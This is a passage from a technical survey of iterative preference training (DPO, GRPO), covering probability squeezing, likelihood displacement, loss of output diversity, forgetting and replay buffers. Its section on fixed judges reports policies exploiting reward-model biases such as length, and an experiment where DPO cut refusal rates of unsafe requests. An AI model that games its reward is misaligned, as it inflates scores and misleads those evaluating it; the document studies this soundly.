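| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 71% | 45% |
| B | 25% | 21% | 36% |
| C | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| D | 5% | 1% | 6% |

Pushing down the unlikely token D lowers its probability by less than 4 percentage points, but A gains 11. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which were not part of the comparison. Pushing down the likely token A has the opposite effect, spreading the probability it loses across B, C and D.

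DPO also raises the probability of the chosen answer, which partly offsets this. While the two answers share the same preceding text, the side effects on other tokens' scores cancel, so the chosen token's score rises and the rejected token's score falls. Once the answers diverge, the model predicts from two different texts, and the side effects no longer fully cancel.

Ren and Sutherland tested their analysis on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. During DPO they tracked the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. All of these eventually became less likely, as probability shifted to the tokens the model already ranked first at each position. Over eight passes through the data, the average log-probability of a sequence of these top-ranked tokens rose from −113 to −63.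 For comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers from −130 to −90.

The effect grows during a long run on fixed pairs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes this to the rejected answers becoming steadily less likely, which moves each update closer to the case of token D. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates well, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studied models that take images as well as text, argues that this reduction is often too weak for rejected answers that are easy to recognise as bad. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the usual training statistics can hide the problem, because the gap between chosen and rejected answers can widen while the chosen answer loses probability. It proposes weakening the push only on rejected answers that are already very unlikely, since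 the others still carry useful information.

Fresh samples should reduce squeezing, because an answer the policy has just generated is less likely to be in a low-probability region. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why DPO on the policy's own answers tends to outperform DPO on a fixed dataset, although their experiments used fixed pairs. They tested a related prediction by fine-tuning a model on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones would start out more likely. Squeezing was weaker, and after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the baseline's in 69% of comparisons, up from 47% before DPO.

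Repetition works against this benefit. Any sharpening affects the next round's samples, and Ren and Sutherland warn that iterative DPO could amplify the model's existing biases this way. In long rounds, answers that were likely when the policy generated them may also be unlikely by the time it trains on them.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for cases in which the chosen answer loses probability while the DPO loss falls. This does little harm if the lost probability moves to equally good answers, but that probability can also go to answers with the opposite meaning.

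They first trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "Yes".

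Their explanation starts from the vectors that a model uses to represent tokens. An update moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the part their vectors share cancels out. The remaining direction may point away from that shared meaning and so raise the probability of tokens that contradict both answers.

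For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar the model's representations of the two answers are. Let H_c be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions in the chosen answer, and H_r the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖²

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of H_c. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen answers gained probability. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

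Their largest experiment shows that preference training can have the opposite of its intended effect even when the model generates both answers in each pair. To make two models refuse unsafe requests more often, they sampled two answers to each request from the model being trained and marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and another reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices were not the cause. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the fall.

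The models in this experiment lost a behaviour they already had, which is more forgetting than narrowing. But narrowing could cause more such losses, because a policy with less varied answers produces more near-duplicate pairs. Best-versus-worst selection may help by choosing answers that are further apart, provided the scores reflect a real difference. If every sample is a refusal, though, even the best and worst are alike. Razin and colleagues generated their pairs once, before training, so they did not test whether the problem grows over several rounds.

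Fresh samples therefore reduce squeezing by making rejected answers more likely under the policy, but they can increase displacement by making the two answers in a pair more similar.

### Over-optimising a fixed judge

A judge may favour long answers, confident phrasing or a particular layout regardless of quality. Xiao and colleagues list length and style among the shortcuts that policies exploit under both DPO and older methods with a separate reward model. If the reference model is updated between rounds, this bias compounds just as a real difference in quality would. If β is 0.1 and the judge gives the longer of two initially equally likely answers an undeserved bonus of 0.05 points, that answer becomes 1.65 times as likely as the shorter one after one exactly solved round and about 148 times as likely after ten.

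Standard evaluations can miss this. In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared model outputs with human-written summaries. DPO on the current policy's answers won 77.2% of the comparisons, while offline DPO won 72.0%. Updating the reference model along with the generator raised the win rate to 89.5%. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the comparisons, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's errors would also have scored higher. Detecting over-optimisation requires a second judge not used in training.

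An experiment with two reward models gives clearer evidence. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own selected outputs for 30 rounds. When a helpfulness model selected the outputs, helpfulness rose and safety, which the selection ignored, fell. When a safety model selected them, the reverse happened.

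Retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers can correct errors that the original comparisons, which covered older answers, could not reveal. It can also strengthen the reward model's errors, as in the "alignment collapse" of Gauthier and colleagues. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers users whose tastes change in response to the model, and identifies drifting preferences and loss of diversity as risks. In its analysis, mixing outside data into each round stabilises the loop. Retraining is therefore more likely to help if the new labels come from people or programs whose standards do not depend on the policy.

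### The theory of retraining on curated outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a simpler loop in which the model learns only from winners. In each round the model generates K outputs, a user picks one, and the next model trains on many such picks. The user chooses each output with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward, so better outputs win more often but not always. If K is very large and training reproduces the distribution of winners exactly, the update is

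p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) · exp( r(y) ) / E_t[ exp(r) ]

where E_t is the average over the current model's outputs. After t rounds, the result is the same as one round of KL-penalised training with β equal to 1/t, which is the pattern that a moving reference produces.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

((K − 1) / K) · Var[ exp(r) ] / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward within the starting model's range. The average converges to its maximum, and the variance goes to zero. This is the variance of the reward, not of the outputs. If twenty answers share the highest reward, the theoretical limit keeps all twenty in their original proportions. A reward model that gives continuous scores will rarely produce exact ties, however, so in practice the limit may contain very few answers.

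A small K slows the process, because no output's probability can grow more than K-fold in one round. Falahati and colleagues simulated 20 rounds with K between 16 and 1,024. Diversity fell gradually at K = 16 or 32 and much faster at larger values, but raising K above 256 made little further difference. The effect of best-versus-worst selection need not level off in this way, because this method favors the extremes more and more strongly as N grows.

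Iterative DPO follows the path that the theory predicts for curation if the reference is updated every round, the judge makes noisy Bradley–Terry choices, and training solves each round exactly. It moves along that path faster, with one round at β = 0.1 equal to ten rounds of curation. If the reference stays fixed, DPO stops at the target of a single round, and the theorem about vanishing variance does not apply. Best-versus-worst selection breaks the assumption of noisy choices. It also stops the updates from weakening as rewards become more alike, as they do in curation, because a ranked pair gets the same initial weight however small the gap in reward. The theory does not account for squeezing or displacement, because it assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training has no unintended effects.

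The theory also confines the model to outputs it could produce at the start, but neural networks can generalise beyond these. Rho and colleagues taught a robot arm to lift an object to 19.8 cm instead of 10.7 cm by repeatedly selecting the higher lifts, over three rounds of 50 attempts each. They did not use DPO, but their result shows that repeated selection can produce new behaviour as well as remove old behaviour.

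### Alternating between conflicting preferences

Ferbach and colleagues also studied adding data from a fixed reference distribution in every round. If half the training data comes from the starting model, every output keeps at least half its original probability, and the average of exp(r) still ends above its starting value. Falahati and colleagues asked whether a model could stay varied without this reference data if the selections reflected more than one preference.

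In *pluralistic curation*, each selection uses one reward function with probability q and a second, conflicting one otherwise. Suppose there are two kinds of output, each scoring three points higher than the other under the reward function that favours it, and q is 0.5. If the first kind starts with 90% of the probability, the large-K update reduces its share to 65% after one round and 53% after two. The rarer kind recovers because it is chosen in most selections that use the function favouring it, even when only a few candidates are of that kind. Averaging the two functions into one score would remove this protection, since the same outputs would then score highest in every selection.

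The proof assumes that the two groups of preferred outputs are separate and that both are present at the start. It also assumes that each function clearly favours its own group, and that no compromise output does well enough under both functions to keep gaining probability. Under these conditions, neither group disappears, and their shares approach q and 1 − q as the preferences become more distinct. Outputs within each group can still become more alike.

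The experiments support the balanced case better than the general one. Falahati and colleagues used a set of small images in ten classes and measured the entropy of the classes the model generated after 25 rounds. Entropy was 0.03 with one preference and 1.10 with two equally frequent preferences. With a 70/30 mixture, it should have been at least about 0.61 if the classes had matched those shares, but it was 0.04, which is almost complete collapse. In the Qwen experiment, alternating equally between helpfulness and safety kept both at competitive levels. About 60% of the two-word sequences in the outputs were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under a single reward model, though varied wording is weak evidence of varied content.

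The protection does not carry over to iterative DPO, because DPO responds to how often one answer beats another, regardless of how rare either has become. Suppose two answers each have a three-point lead under their own judge, and the first answer's judge labels 60% of the pairs. The first answer then wins about 59% of the comparisons, which DPO converts into a score advantage of 0.37. With β at 0.1, each exactly solved round multiplies the first answer's odds by about 39. If the reference is updated each round, the second answer soon disappears, while pluralistic curation would settle near a 60/40 split. With a fixed reference, the factor of 39 would apply only once. Alternating judges in DPO preserves the original ratio only if each answer wins exactly half the comparisons.

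## What has been measured: repeated training against offline training

If the causes described so far are right, repeated training should narrow a policy more than offline training does. A clean test would start both from the same model, use the same prompts and number of updates, vary only how often the latest policy replaces the generator, and compare fresh answers from the finished policies. None of the experiments below does all of this. Lanchantin and colleagues come closest, but they tracked variety only through token entropy, and their measurement can't show whether the offline policy narrowed. Much of the evidence on forgetting, however, suggests that models that train on their own fresh answers tend to keep more of their earlier abilities than models trained offline.

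### Scores as the generator changes more often

All runs in this comparison started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each test problem and reported the average accuracy.

| Training | Updates between replacements | MATH500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | no replacement | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
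| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO gained about 6 points on MATH500, and the other four runs gained 10 to 12. The differences among those four are little more than their standard errors, which is too small to rank them. Replacing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as replacing it after every update.

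The online and semi-online DPO runs also updated the reference model during training, while the offline run kept it fixed. Their advantage over offline DPO could therefore come from the updated reference, from training on newly generated responses, or from both. But GRPO scored about the same as the online and semi-online runs with a fixed reference, so updating the reference was not necessary for the gain.

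The chat experiments separate the two more clearly because the reference stayed fixed in every run. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o, judged the answers on two benchmarks of user requests. AlpacaEval gives a length-adjusted win rate against a baseline model, and Arena-Hard uses harder requests.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
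|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The gap between offline and online DPO is much larger here than in mathematics, at 12 to 30 points depending on the benchmark and judge. Neither judge was the reward model that labelled the training pairs, so the scores cannot be due solely to the policy exploiting errors specific to that model. The policy did exploit one such error, a bias towards length, which made its answers longer during training. The team therefore chose the checkpoint with the best reward after adjusting for length.

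### What the entropy measurements can and cannot show

During training, Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the next-token entropy over the answers in each batch. On mathematics tasks, it fell substantially in every training regime except offline DPO. They warn that offline training may also have reduced entropy without this measurement showing it, because the offline answers all came from the starting model rather than the model being trained. The result is therefore good evidence that online training lowers entropy, but weak evidence that offline training does not.

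Better accuracy would also be expected to cause some of the fall, since wrong answers tend to have higher token entropy. The experiments did not count distinct solution methods, so they do not show how many the policy lost.

Entropy also fell under GRPO and under online DPO with a fixed reference, so reward differences accumulating through a moving reference can't fully explain the drop. Discarding most of the sampled answers does not seem to be the main cause either. Performance barely changed when the team paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, and adding the GRPO loss to this version made no substantial difference to reward or entropy. The chosen answers did not lose much probability during training, which fits the prediction that fresh samples weaken the squeezing effect.

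Entropy fell less on chat requests than in mathematics, even though the mathematics run had the stronger penalty (β was 0.1, against 0.01 for chat). Both runs kept the reference fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that a reward model's graded scores may be gentler than a checker's 0 or 1. Chat answers may also have narrowed in content while their wording stayed varied, as the stories written by the fully trained Olmo 3 models did, and token entropy would not reveal that.

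In mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed made online DPO more likely to collapse into very short answers, with lower reward on held-out problems. Early in training, short answers were more often correct than long ones, and an unstable run could push the resulting preference for short answers too far.

### Entropy also depends on the optimiser's details

Work on RLVR gives further reasons for caution in reading an entropy curve. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derived an approximate rule for how one update changes the entropy at a given position:

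change in entropy ∝ −E[ A(a) · L(a) · π(a) ]

Here a is a token drawn from the policy, A(a) is its advantage, and L(a) is its log-probability minus the average log-probability at that position. Reinforcing a token lowers entropy if the token was already likely and raises it if the token was unlikely. A pretrained model's high-probability tokens are often correct, so entropy tends to fall even when every sample is fresh.

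Reusing samples made entropy fall further. In experiments with Qwen-3, models trained with GRPO, which made several updates from each batch of answers, lost nearly 90% of their entropy. Models trained with RLOO, a related method that made one update per batch, lost considerably less. A variant that reused samples but left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation behaved much like GRPO, so the division did not cause the larger loss. Among these methods, which all generate new answers regularly, the one with the freshest data kept the most entropy. This counts against a simple rule that fresher samples always narrow a policy more, although it doesn't compare online with offline training.

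Numerical precision can also affect entropy. GRPO's clipping rule uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Petrenko and colleagues showed that a common 16-bit number format biases this ratio upwards, so the rule blocks increases for unlikely tokens too early. In one setting, entropy rose instead of collapsing after they corrected the rounding and changed the format. Some of the collapse other teams have reported may therefore be an artefact of their software.

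Entropy can fall even when there is nothing to learn. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with a coin flip. They found that clipping still made the policy more deterministic, and that lower entropy alone did not improve performance. But clipping can't explain the results of Lanchantin and colleagues, because DPO doesn't use it and they ran GRPO on fresh samples without it.

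### Variety over successive rounds

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, measured variety directly in models trained iteratively on problems with known answers. They first fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on reference solutions to commonsense, mathematics and programming problems. In each later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers to every problem. Iterative DPO then trained the model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, iterative fine-tuning used only the correct answers, and a third version alternated between the two methods.

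Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 61.8% after the initial fine-tuning. Its best scores after that were 71.0% under iterative DPO, 68.9% under iterative fine-tuning and 72.8% under alternation.

The team measured variety in the Mistral runs in three ways: distinct word sequences, embedding distance and, for mathematics, the share of distinct equations. All three declined over the rounds among correct answers as well as incorrect ones, so the removal of mistakes can't account for the whole decline. Iterative DPO, which uses a pairwise loss, kept slightly more variety of meaning than iterative fine-tuning.

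Wu and colleagues also gave the first model up to 64 attempts at the problems that it had missed and a later model had solved. It solved nearly all of them. Most of the gain therefore came from more reliably producing solutions the first model could already find, as one would expect when repeated training reinforces answers the model can already sample.

Their tests on unfamiliar problems are harder to interpret. After training the models on GSM8K, they tested them on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Iterative DPO improved overall accuracy, while the other two methods reduced it. The relative gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels widened under all three, and the team concluded that iterative DPO had gained on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. But the relative gap can widen even when accuracy on hard problems improves. If accuracy rose from 50%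 to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the gap by their formula would grow from 0.80 to 0.82.

The experiment's main limitation here is that it had no offline control. Variety fell as rounds accumulated, but the same number of updates on one fixed set of pairs might also have reduced it. Variety also declined across rounds in the DIVE experiments, which tested replay in repeated preference training, and d'Aliberti and colleagues observed a loss of solution modes under RLVR.

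Quality can fall with further rounds too. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), iterative DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.7% in the second round, then dropped to 23.4% in the third. The third round reached 31.6% when the reference was an average of the earlier models, so the choice of reference seems to have contributed to the decline. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports a loop in which the rejected answers came from the original model and the chosen answers came from a model already trained to show a particular trait. When each cycle continued from the previous model, two of the traits grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme, and sentences became much shorter.

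A narrower task gave a more favourable result. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports up to six rounds of DPO on a model that describes the contents of another model's internal activations. The model almost never gave the same generic output for different inputs, although repetition within each output increased. Each input in this task has its own correct description, so the result is about differences between prompts and provides little evidence about the variety of answers to one prompt.

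### How much narrowing happens without repetition

The developers of the Olmo 3 models released the intermediate versions, so researchers can measure the loss of diversity at each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues followed three lineages from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Think was trained to reason at length before answering, Instruct was trained to answer directly, and RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning alone. The table gives the change in average embedding distance over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

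| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of Think's loss of variety came before preference training. Its fine-tuning data was about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop to the uniformity of those answers. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the narrowed Think model and used data from several sources. It raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level, so there was more for DPO to remove.

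So the effect of DPO appears to depend heavily on the training before it. But the comparison is observational, because the two lineages also used somewhat different preference pairs. In both cases, DPO was a single stage on a fixed set of 200,000 to 260,000 pairs, so offline preference training can remove a good deal of variety on its own. This is another reason not to treat the flat offline entropy curve of Lanchantin and colleagues as evidence of no narrowing.

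RL-Zero's 93% is not strong evidence that online reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models also learned less. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A policy that has changed little usually keeps most of its variety. When the developers applied reinforcement learning to Instruct after DPO, it removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, the largest loss on any task from a single stage other than fine-tuning. The amount of variety kept also depended on the reward. RL-Zero models trained on checkable instructions kept 99% on average, and those trained on code kept 88%.

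### Removing wrong answers or narrowing among right ones

These percentages include the variety lost when a model stops making mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured the correct answers alone. Suppose the distance over all answers falls from 0.30 to 0.10, a drop of 0.20, while the distance among correct answers falls from 0.18 to 0.08, a drop of 0.10. Half of the overall drop then persists among correct answers and counts as narrowing, while the other half comes from removing errors.

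In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the drop persisted among correct answers, compared with 83% for formatting instructions and 38% for short Python exercises. On HumanEval, another programming test, less than 10% persisted, but this figure may be too low because embedding distance can miss differences in how programs work. Think's correct HumanEval solutions were much more alike in code structure than the base model's.

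The loss of variety among correct answers can weaken majority voting, which improves accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most common result. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a version of Think with its reasoning switched off both had an accuracy of about 49%. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from majority voting, compared with 7 for the Think version.

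### Less forgetting with fresh samples

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained each model on one target task, then measured its gain on that task and its average loss on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. The target tasks were checkable instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percentage points. A negative loss means a slight improvement.

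| Trained on | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The fine-tuning answers came from a larger Llama model, so the two approaches differed in both data and method. Further experiments suggest that the data explains the difference in forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, learned less but also mostly avoided forgetting.

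The most relevant comparison for repeated training comes from fine-tuning models on their own correct answers. Forgetting was severe when the starting model wrote all the answers in advance. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. When Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters wrote new answers at the start of every pass through the data, they matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy on the target task, with little or no forgetting. Refreshing the answers once per pass was enough, and iterative preference training similarly refreshes its data once per round.

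Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar conclusion with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They varied the training settings widely and compared models with similar scores on the new task. Forgetting correlated with the KL divergence between the starting and trained policies, measured on the new task's prompts. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

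They also ran one test with a preference loss, SimPO, an offline method that compares chosen and rejected answers without a reference policy. On the science questions, SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, while two methods that used fresh samples caused less. This test is the closest either study comes to preference training, and it suggests that learning from rejected answers does not by itself protect earlier abilities. But the rejected answers came from another model, and the test did not include an online version of the same loss.

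A model's distance from its starting point only partly predicts how much it forgets. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, training on its own initial answers moved it less than training on the larger model's answers (a divergence of 3.0 against 9.2) but caused slightly more forgetting (14.0 points against 11.9).

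Fresh samples also don't guarantee that a model will retain its abilities. In Lanchantin and colleagues' fully online chat run, the model lost about 12 points on MATH500, and its AMC23 accuracy fell from 23.7% to 15.0%. That run used a weak penalty and up to 48 passes through its 1,000 prompts, while the GRPO runs in *Retaining by Doing* made two passes through their data. The small number of prompts doesn't fully explain the loss, because the mathematics-trained model that continued on 100,000 chat prompts also ended below the original level. A reward model that favours long answers may pull the policy further from its old behaviour than a checker would. The offline chat run has no mathematics score, so we can't tell whether offline DPO would have caused more or less forgetting.

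### How less forgetting and less variety can occur together

Forgetting affects the policy's behaviour on prompts that are not part of the current training, while narrowing affects the range of its answers to a single prompt. An update can cause almost no forgetting and still change that range.

Chen and colleagues use a policy made of two bell curves, one for existing knowledge and one for the new task, to illustrate how old abilities survive training. Fine-tuning on outside data pushes the policy to cover a distant target, partly by taking probability away from the old curve. Training on the policy's own samples mostly moves the new curve towards the target and leaves the old one in place. This protection weakens when the target is far away, and it depends on the policy starting with two curves. When the policy had only one, training on its own samples caused slightly more forgetting than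 fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues offer a more formal account. Sampling answers from a policy and keeping only the correct ones gives the fully correct distribution closest to that policy in KL divergence. They prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the fully correct policy closest to the starting policy, among those the model can represent. That policy would keep the correct answers in their original proportions. However, their proof treats training as a sequence of exact projections, whereas the gradient updates of a softmax policy favour answers that are already common.

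The earlier example with two correct answers shows how little this drift adds to the KL divergence. The starting policy gave probabilities of 0.3 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.6 to the wrong answer. Suppose training raises accuracy to 99%.

| Odds of A over B at 99% accuracy | KL divergence from the starting policy | Pairwise correct-mode diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 (original proportions) | 2.09 | 0.38 |
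| 24 to 1 (after the sampling loop) | 2.20 | 0.08 |

*RL's Razor* found that this version of the divergence best predicted forgetting. Diversity falls by about four fifths, but the divergence rises by only about 5%, because most of it comes from removing the wrong answer, which both policies have done. If forgetting depends mainly on this divergence, a policy that has nearly lost B should forget only slightly more than one that has kept it.

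A narrowed policy may still be worse at learning a new task. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by operating simulated apps, and also tried the reverse order. In both orders, models that had lost most of their entropy under GRPO did worse on the second task than models trained with methods that preserved entropy.

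## What a replay buffer stores and how it changes the update

A replay buffer can counter forgetting and the loss of rare answers, because later updates can use examples that the current policy might no longer produce. Its effect depends on what it stores, which examples it admits, which it drops, and how a stored example enters the loss. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from reinforcement learning, either in games or on tasks where a checker grades the answers. The discussion of replay in DPO below relies mainly on calculation.

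### From faster learning to less forgetting

*Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) proposed experience replay as a way to learn faster. Lin's agent had to survive in a simulated world with food, obstacles and enemies. Standard algorithms used each experience once and discarded it, which Lin considered wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as injuries, harm the agent. The agent therefore stored each experience as four items (the situation, the action, the new situation and the reward) and trained on it repeatedly.

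Lin also warned against replaying one experience too often. If an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time, an agent that trains many times on one instance without the penalty will rate the action as harmless. Replaying a stored preference pair carries a similar risk, because the pair records a single judgement that the judge might have reversed on another occasion.

Lin also skipped stored actions that the current policy would rarely choose. For one algorithm, a cut-off probability of about 0.2 worked best. In a language model, this rule would exclude the rare answers that replay is supposed to keep. But Lin used it because old actions distort the agent's estimate of how good each situation is under its current policy, and neither DPO nor GRPO maintains such an estimate.

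Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, used replay to counter forgetting. They trained a network on three tasks in a simulated 3D world, one after another in a repeating cycle. Half of the training data was new and half came from the buffer. They also added a "cloning" penalty, which applied when the network's outputs on stored situations moved away from the stored outputs. The table shows the average score over the whole run.

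| Training | Exploring | Collecting | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| Tasks in sequence, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Half replay, with cloning | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Half replay, without cloning | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| Replay only, with cloning | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

Replay removed most of the forgetting, and 25% replay scored almost as well as 50%. Training only on stored data slowed the learning of new tasks, especially those that arrived late and made up a small part of the buffer.

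These tasks barely interfered with one another when the team trained them all at once, so replay could maintain performance on one without reducing it on another. But in preference training, an old preference may conflict with a new one. The experiment also measured only forgetting and did not measure the variety of behaviour within a task.

### Storing, admitting and dropping examples

The simplest item to store is a prompt. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) stored only prompts and had the current policy write new answers each time, so no answers were stale. They kept prompts that the policy answered correctly 25% to 75% of the time and prioritized those near 50%, where the learning signal in GRPO is strongest. They waited ten steps before reusing a prompt and dropped it after 15 uses. Accuracy in mathematics rose faster at first than with ordinary training, but the two then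 converged. Replaying prompts can help the policy practice a neglected skill again, but it can't bring back an answer that the policy no longer samples.

To bring back such an answer, the buffer has to store the answer itself. The system in *DyJR* (2026), an RLVR study, stores correct answers together with the prompt, the training step and the probability that the generating policy gave to each token. A later update can use these probabilities to measure how far the policy has moved, without running the old model again. A buffer for DPO needs both answers and the preference label. It can also store their log-probabilities under the reference policy, which adds only two numbers per pair.

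The admission rule determines how much of the policy's narrowing carries over to the buffer. At each step, *DyJR* samples eight answers from the policy for each of 512 prompts and adds correct answers to the buffer until it fills a quota. It starts with prompts whose eight answers were all correct and moves to harder ones only if the quota isn't full. The quota is 20% of all answers for the first 20 steps and 5% after that.

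With this rule, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 34.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 29.8% for GRPO alone. Keeping the quota at 20% throughout gave 34.2%, but starting at 10% gave 32.4% and starting at 5% gave 31.3%. The early examples therefore seem to matter most, perhaps because they date from before the policy's outputs narrowed. Most of these variants had only one run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

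If a buffer admits correct answers in proportion to how often the policy writes them, common solution modes also dominate the buffer. To prevent this, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each mode.

A full buffer also needs a rule for what to drop. *DyJR* uses a rolling buffer, which drops the oldest entries, and keeps answers for eight steps. Rolnick and colleagues dropped entries at random through *reservoir sampling*, which keeps the buffer a uniform sample of all the agent's experience. They found that in a run of 900 million frames, a buffer of 5 million worked nearly as well as one of 450 million, with slightly more forgetting. d'Aliberti and colleagues never replace the stored example of a mode when the policy finds that mode again.

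The rules for keeping and removing examples determine which policies the buffer represents. A rolling buffer reflects recent policies, one that removes examples at random reflects the average of all policies so far, and a permanent store reflects the policies that filled it.

### How a stored answer enters the loss

Suppose the policy gave a correct answer 10% probability when the buffer stored it, but now gives it 0.1%. The loss determines how strongly replay reinforces this answer.

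*Importance weighting* corrects for the answer having come from an older policy. It multiplies the answer's contribution to a policy-gradient update by its current probability divided by its stored probability, a ratio of 0.01 here. On average, this gives the same update as fresh sampling, including the extra reinforcement for answers that are already common. The rare answer is less likely to be missing from a batch, but it still contributes very little to the update. Rolnick and colleagues used a version that caps large ratios, which limits noise but doesn't help an answer whose ratio has fallen.

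*Likelihood training* raises the probability of the stored answer. d'Aliberti and colleagues use a loss equal to the answer's negative log-probability divided by its length, averaged over the modes stored for the prompt. In the softmax model with one score per answer, and without the division by length, the push on the answer's score is 1 − p, or 0.999 in this example. The expected push from fresh samples is p times the advantage, which is at most 0.001 if rewards are 0 or 1. Likelihood training can therefore recover an answer that the policy has almost stopped producing. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove, in an idealised analysis with a fixed buffer, that the probability of a stored mode stays above a positive minimum.

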